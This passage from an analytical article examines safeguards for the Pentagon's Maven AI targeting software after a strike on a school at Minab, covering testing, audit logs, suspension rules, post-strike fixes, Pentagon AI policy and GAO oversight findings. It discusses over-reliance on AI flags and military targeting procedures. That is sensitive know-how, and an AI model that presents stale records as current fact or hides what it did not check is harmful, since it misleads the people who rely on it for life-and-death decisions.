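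Current and former officials told Allam that the policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. Some of them presumably worked on the programme, so they are well informed but not neutral. In Afghanistan, a rough comparison, NATO began tracking civilian casualties and tightened its rules on air strikes. The UN then attributed 440 civilian deaths to Afghan and international forces in 2010, 26 per cent fewer than in 2009, although the fighting had intensified. The new rules probably account for much of that fall, but the figures don't show how much was due to the rules and how much to the staff who tracked casualties.

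The effect of the cuts on capacity is clearer. If each review takes half an hour, ten people can review 1,000 targets in about a week, while one person needs 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks.

### Testing, logs and pauses

Testing a tool before use helps keep planners from relying on abilities it doesn't have. A command could give Maven 200 folders on known buildings, 20 of them with stale records, and count how many of the 20 it flags. If it flagged none, planners would know not to rely on it to warn them about stale records. Such a test would take days rather than months, though collecting realistic examples would take longer. The folders should come from the region where the command will fight, since Maven reportedly did much worse in the Philippines than in Afghanistan.

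Tests also have to be repeated when a model is replaced. By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved all Maven work from Anthropic's Claude to other models, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who is quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Neither remark indicates how often a model presents an old entry as a current fact, and a test of Claude's summaries would be little guide to Grok's.

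The Pentagon has fewer people to oversee operational testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its operational test office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and gave it seven days to end contractor support, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list in 2025, according to Legis1, which cites a GAO audit published in June 2026. With 30 posts, that would be nearly six programmes per post, although staffing has since partly recovered. It is unclear whether Maven is on the list.

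Logs can show whether a reviewer ignored a warning or never received one, though they don't prevent the first mistake. The recordings from the Vincennes settled a similar question about the airliner's altitude. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September that lawmakers should ask whether people can audit a system's decisions afterwards. He also warned that recommendations from complex systems can be hard to reconstruct. A log should therefore include the screen as the user saw it, the model's version, the records the model retrieved, and the final approval. Storage is cheap, but the log may be used as evidence against the people who keep it.

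Pausing the use of a system after grave harm is meant to prevent a repeat of the mistake. In *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson proposes that when there is credible evidence of such harm, the system should be suspended in comparable missions until an independent review is complete. He borrows the idea from software engineering, where a team may stop releasing new features once a service has failed too often. The Red Cross has recommended re-testing or suspending military AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability, safety or legality.

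The Patriot shootdowns illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of this proposal. Ten days after a battery destroyed the British Tornado, Patriot missiles killed an American pilot. A general halt to automatic engagements might have saved him, but it could also have exposed troops to the Iraqi missiles that Patriot was intercepting. A narrower halt might not have prevented the second shootdown, which involved a different kind of error.

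Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Suspending it entirely would have stopped much of the campaign or forced staff back to slower methods that used the same outdated records. A pause limited to fixed sites with expired intelligence would disrupt the campaign far less and more directly address the kind of failure that occurred at Minab.

### What changed after Minab

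Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. The military also feeds more open-source information into targeting and has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

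Using open-source data may be the most valuable change, because a school's website or a public map can contradict a target folder even when all the documents in it are consistent.

Pentagon officials stress that Maven doesn't add or remove targets by itself, so a flag has no effect until a person acts on it. Maven also can't correct the official database. If it flags a school and a planner deletes the target, the old entry stays in the database for the next list unless somebody files a correction.

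Staff reportedly relied too much on Maven to flag stale records, and the remedy gives Maven that function. One objection is that people now have more reason to rely on Maven for this, and may assume that the software has cleared any target it doesn't flag.

Albergotti's sources also made the counterargument that software can catch what people missed. A program can run an internet search on every target, whereas a person may get bored after checking hundreds.

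Some invented numbers show what the dispute turns on. Suppose a list contains ten wrong targets and reviewers alone catch five, so five remain.

| The new check catches | Reviewers then | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | Catch half of the rest, as before | 2 |
| 6 of 10 | Stop checking | 4 |
| 3 of 10 | Catch half of the rest, as before | 3.5 |
| 3 of 10 | Stop checking | 7 |

If the software is better than the reviewers, even complete reliance on it leaves fewer errors than before. If it catches only three, the reviewers have to find at least two of the remaining seven to avoid making things worse. (The errors that software misses may also be harder for people to find, which the table ignores.)

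On balance, the reply seems stronger for Minab, where public evidence was plentiful and human review had already failed several times. It would be weaker for a site with little public evidence, such as a clinic with no website. Nobody outside the programme knows how many errors the new check catches, so the Pentagon would have to test it, and then test whether its reviewers still examine targets themselves.

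Software would help if it searched for evidence against approving a target and never issued an approval itself. It would list each source it searched and its date, and the reviewer would still have to do her own blind review of a recent image.

### The rules in force

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A planning tool like Maven informs people who then choose a target, so on an ordinary reading the directive does not cover it. A missile that flies to the building a person selected can satisfy the directive even if the building is a school.

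The Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo, apply to AI more broadly and call for measures such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. A strategy and implementation pathway followed in 2022. It describes plans to make AI systems ethical, reliable and subject to suitable human oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review of these efforts, pointed out that the tenets are "a memo" and not a department instruction (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)).

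Under a January 2026 memo, however, the department is to become an "AI-first" fighting force, and the accompanying strategy is to redesign military work around current AI. In a speech that month, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He may be right about some uses, such as logistics or defence against incoming missiles. But for a school on a target list, a delay of a few days would have done little harm compared with the mistake.

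GAO published its review on 14 October 2026. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, and 29 of the pathway's 64 efforts were incomplete as of April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The division's working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the department told GAO that during this gap they had problems that more collaboration could have eased.

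GAO also surveyed officials about ten of more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, four said its requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anybody would monitor it continuously after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, so these answers can't be generalized to all 300. They also concern procedures rather than errors. A fully staffed division would not have corrected the Minab record, but it might have made sure that Maven's users knew what the software didn't check.

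The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to fill the staffing gap and to give the council a formal charter, but had carried out neither by 22 October. GAO also asked lawmakers to consider ordering action on two older recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. One of them deals with identifying the department's AI workforce, which the Pentagon could not fully do at the time of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

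Among several proposals in Congress's annual defence bill is a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the Senate version to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). However, humans had that authority at Minab. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

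The House committee's version addresses the problem more directly. Hudson reports that it would require the Pentagon's AI policy to also cover software that helps plan operations, develop targets, match weapons to them or recommend attacks. This would include tools like Maven, but its effect would depend on what the policy then required of them.

None of this is law yet. The House narrowly passed its bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in protest over the war, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Negotiators were still working on a final text in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026), and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced.

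### The Minab record, with each safeguard in place

The database label was outdated, the pictures in use were old, and the 2019 remark was in another system. The folder did not include the school's website, a 2016 image showing a fence and a separate entrance, or a December 2025 satellite image in which dozens of children are visible, according to the Turkish outlet Harici.

| Safeguard | Would it have exposed the school? |
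|---|---|
| Date shown | No, but it would have given a reason to look |
| Hard expiry | Not by itself, but the site would have left the list until somebody rechecked it |
| Linked systems | Yes if the remark mentioned a school; otherwise only a doubt |
| Provenance | No, but it might have shown how old the basis for the label was |
| Abstention | Only with a rule about the age of the evidence |
| "Not checked" label | No, but it would have corrected the belief that Maven had looked |
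| Blind look at the December 2025 image | Probably |
| Prompt for a source outside the folder | Probably, if the reviewer did the search |
| Comparison with public maps | Probably, if the maps included the school |
| Mandatory vetting | Unclear; it depends on whether the agencies used a new image |
| Civilian-harm review | Probably |
| Testing before use | No, but it could have shown staff that Maven raised no alarm |
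| Logs or a pause | No, since both come after the harm |

In the blind look, a reviewer would get the December image with the building outlined but not labeled. She would see a walled yard with its own entrance, and perhaps the pitch and painted markings. The children would be only a few pixels each and might pass for recruits if the image were labeled "barracks". Without that label, "school" is a much more natural answer. Her answer would then conflict with the database entry, so the target would go to someone else before it reached a commander.

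The map comparison could work even if the software failed to match the school to the right building. It would still show a school beside a naval facility, and a planner checking the distance between them would have to look at the picture. The flag should also require someone to establish which building is which, so that the planner doesn't spare the wrong one.

Hard expiry is the only safeguard in the table that could have spared the building on 28 February without anyone finding out what it was. It would also have removed every other old record from the list, including the correct ones. To strike the site, the commanders who set the alerts aside would have had to restore it by name.
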